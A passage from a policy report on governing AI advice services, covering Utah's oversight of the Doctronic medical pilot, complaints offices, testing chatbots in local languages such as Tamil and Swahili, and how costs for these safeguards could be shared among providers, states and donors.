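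Utah has most of these powers but divides them among several offices. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy tells patients to take general concerns to the AI office, complaints about a practitioner to the licensing division and complaints about deceptive business practices to the consumer protection division. A patient who has received the wrong medicine may not know which office to contact. A single phone number, with staff who pass each complaint to the right office, would be easier to use.

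The AI office also audits the companies in its pilots, publishes their agreements and can end an agreement at any time. Companies accept this control because they want relief from state rules. If a company offers a general chatbot that gives medical advice and doesn't seek that relief, the office has no agreement to end. A state also cannot waive federal rules, and Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's AI might need federal approval as a medical device.

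Existing professional bodies can also apply pressure. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter about the Doctronic pilot, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected that the state had gone ahead without consulting it, and argued that every refill needs a fresh clinical assessment. A working group of board members now meets regularly with the state's AI office. A State of Utah presentation to the board lists improvements to the pilot, including clearer liability terms, independent checks of Doctronic's data and the removal of a drug. It isn't clear how many of these resulted from the board's objections.

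A country without such a board could start with the services its ministries buy and write access to records into the contracts. For a general chatbot, the office could collect conversations from users who complain, but it would need a law or the provider's cooperation to see anything else. The office's main cost would be salaries.

The best evidence for a complaints office comes from Ghana, where giving mobile money customers a number to call with complaints reduced overcharging, as did teaching them the official prices. Those complaints were about a fee anyone could look up. An office that handles complaints about medical advice would need more expertise and reach fewer clear answers.

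### Testing in local languages and conditions

Local testing finds mistakes that developers elsewhere wouldn't think to look for. Dennison and colleagues describe an Indian veterinary chatbot, VetBot, that gave treatments for goats when farmers asked in Tamil about lambs, because the Tamil word for lamb, *semmari aadu*, contains the word for goat, *aadu*. FarmerChat, which advises farmers in India and Africa, needed a safeguard against speech software that could transcribe "mushroom" as "masoor", a type of lentil.

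A standard test of speech software counts every wrong word equally, but a wrong crop name or quantity can ruin the advice. The FarmerChat team therefore prepared correct transcripts of farmers' recordings and penalized mistakes in crops, pests, diseases, units and numbers more heavily. These words made up about 20% of the farmers' vocabulary. Speech models' scores varied a lot on this test, and the team could choose the best model for each language.

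Speech software has to suit the conditions where it will be used, as well as the language. An organisation that built software to assess children's reading first recorded their voices with noise-cancelling microphones. The software did badly in real, noisy surroundings, so the team had to record again. In total it gathered about 2,500 hours of speech from 180,000 children. Volunteers alone spent 475 hours labelling part of it.

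Testing also has to continue after release. When the Indian state of Rajasthan introduced a payment for families with a baby girl, ASHABot couldn't answer questions about it until experts noticed the gap and added the scheme to its library. Staff reviewed PROMPTS's answers in Hausa, a West African language, until its developers trusted those answers. Its Swahili model had been tested more and could reply directly.

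These examples are good evidence that local experts find real errors, though none of the projects compared users' outcomes with and without local testing. The teams lacked the time and money to check for subtler harms such as caste bias, so they checked only accuracy and obvious dangers. Some languages also had too little technology to test. For example, most models didn't support Oromo, which people speak in an Ethiopian area where FarmerChat worked.

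### Who could provide and pay for each safeguard

A provider could start most of these safeguards without waiting for a government, but users would then depend on the provider to keep them running when money is short. A state can make the safeguards compulsory, and neighbouring countries could share some of the work.

| Safeguard | Can a provider supply it alone? | What needs a state | What countries could share | Who would probably pay |
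|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid staff for escalation | Yes, for advice | Licences, and clinics that accept referrals | A help desk in a common language | The provider, or a ministry or donor for a free service |
| Staged release | Yes | Power to stop a provider skipping a stage | Results from earlier releases | The provider |
| Follow-up of users | Yes, with users' consent | Access to hospital and death records | Reports of harmful answers | The provider or a donor |
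| Liability insurance | Yes, if an insurer will sell it | A rule making it compulsory | A common insurance fund | The provider, which may pass the cost to users |
| Complaints office | No, because it wouldn't be independent | Power to obtain records and order corrections | Investigators and technical experts | Governments, perhaps through a fee on providers |
| Local testing | Yes, with local experts | Up-to-date official rules and drug lists | Test questions for common languages and diseases | The provider or a donor |

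Swahili is a good candidate for shared tests because Kenya and Tanzania could use many of the same questions. They would still need separate answers about which drugs each country allows or how long a tenant has to respond to a lawsuit.

Charging users is the simplest way to pay for these safeguards, but a subscription like Nolla's would exclude many of the people who have no doctor. Charging providers would spread the cost. A yearly fee of 10 cents per user would raise $50,000 in a country with 500,000 users, enough for only a very small complaints office. Ten such countries could together raise $500,000 and hire investigators whom none could afford alone. Providers would also be less likely to withdraw from ten countries than from one to avoid the fee.

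Whoever pays, the provider shouldn't choose its own examiner, because an examiner who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Utah now plans to use evaluators approved by its AI office to examine new proposals. Countries with few such experts could let a regional fund hire them, while local staff answer complaints in the user's language and visit the clinic or court to find out what happened.
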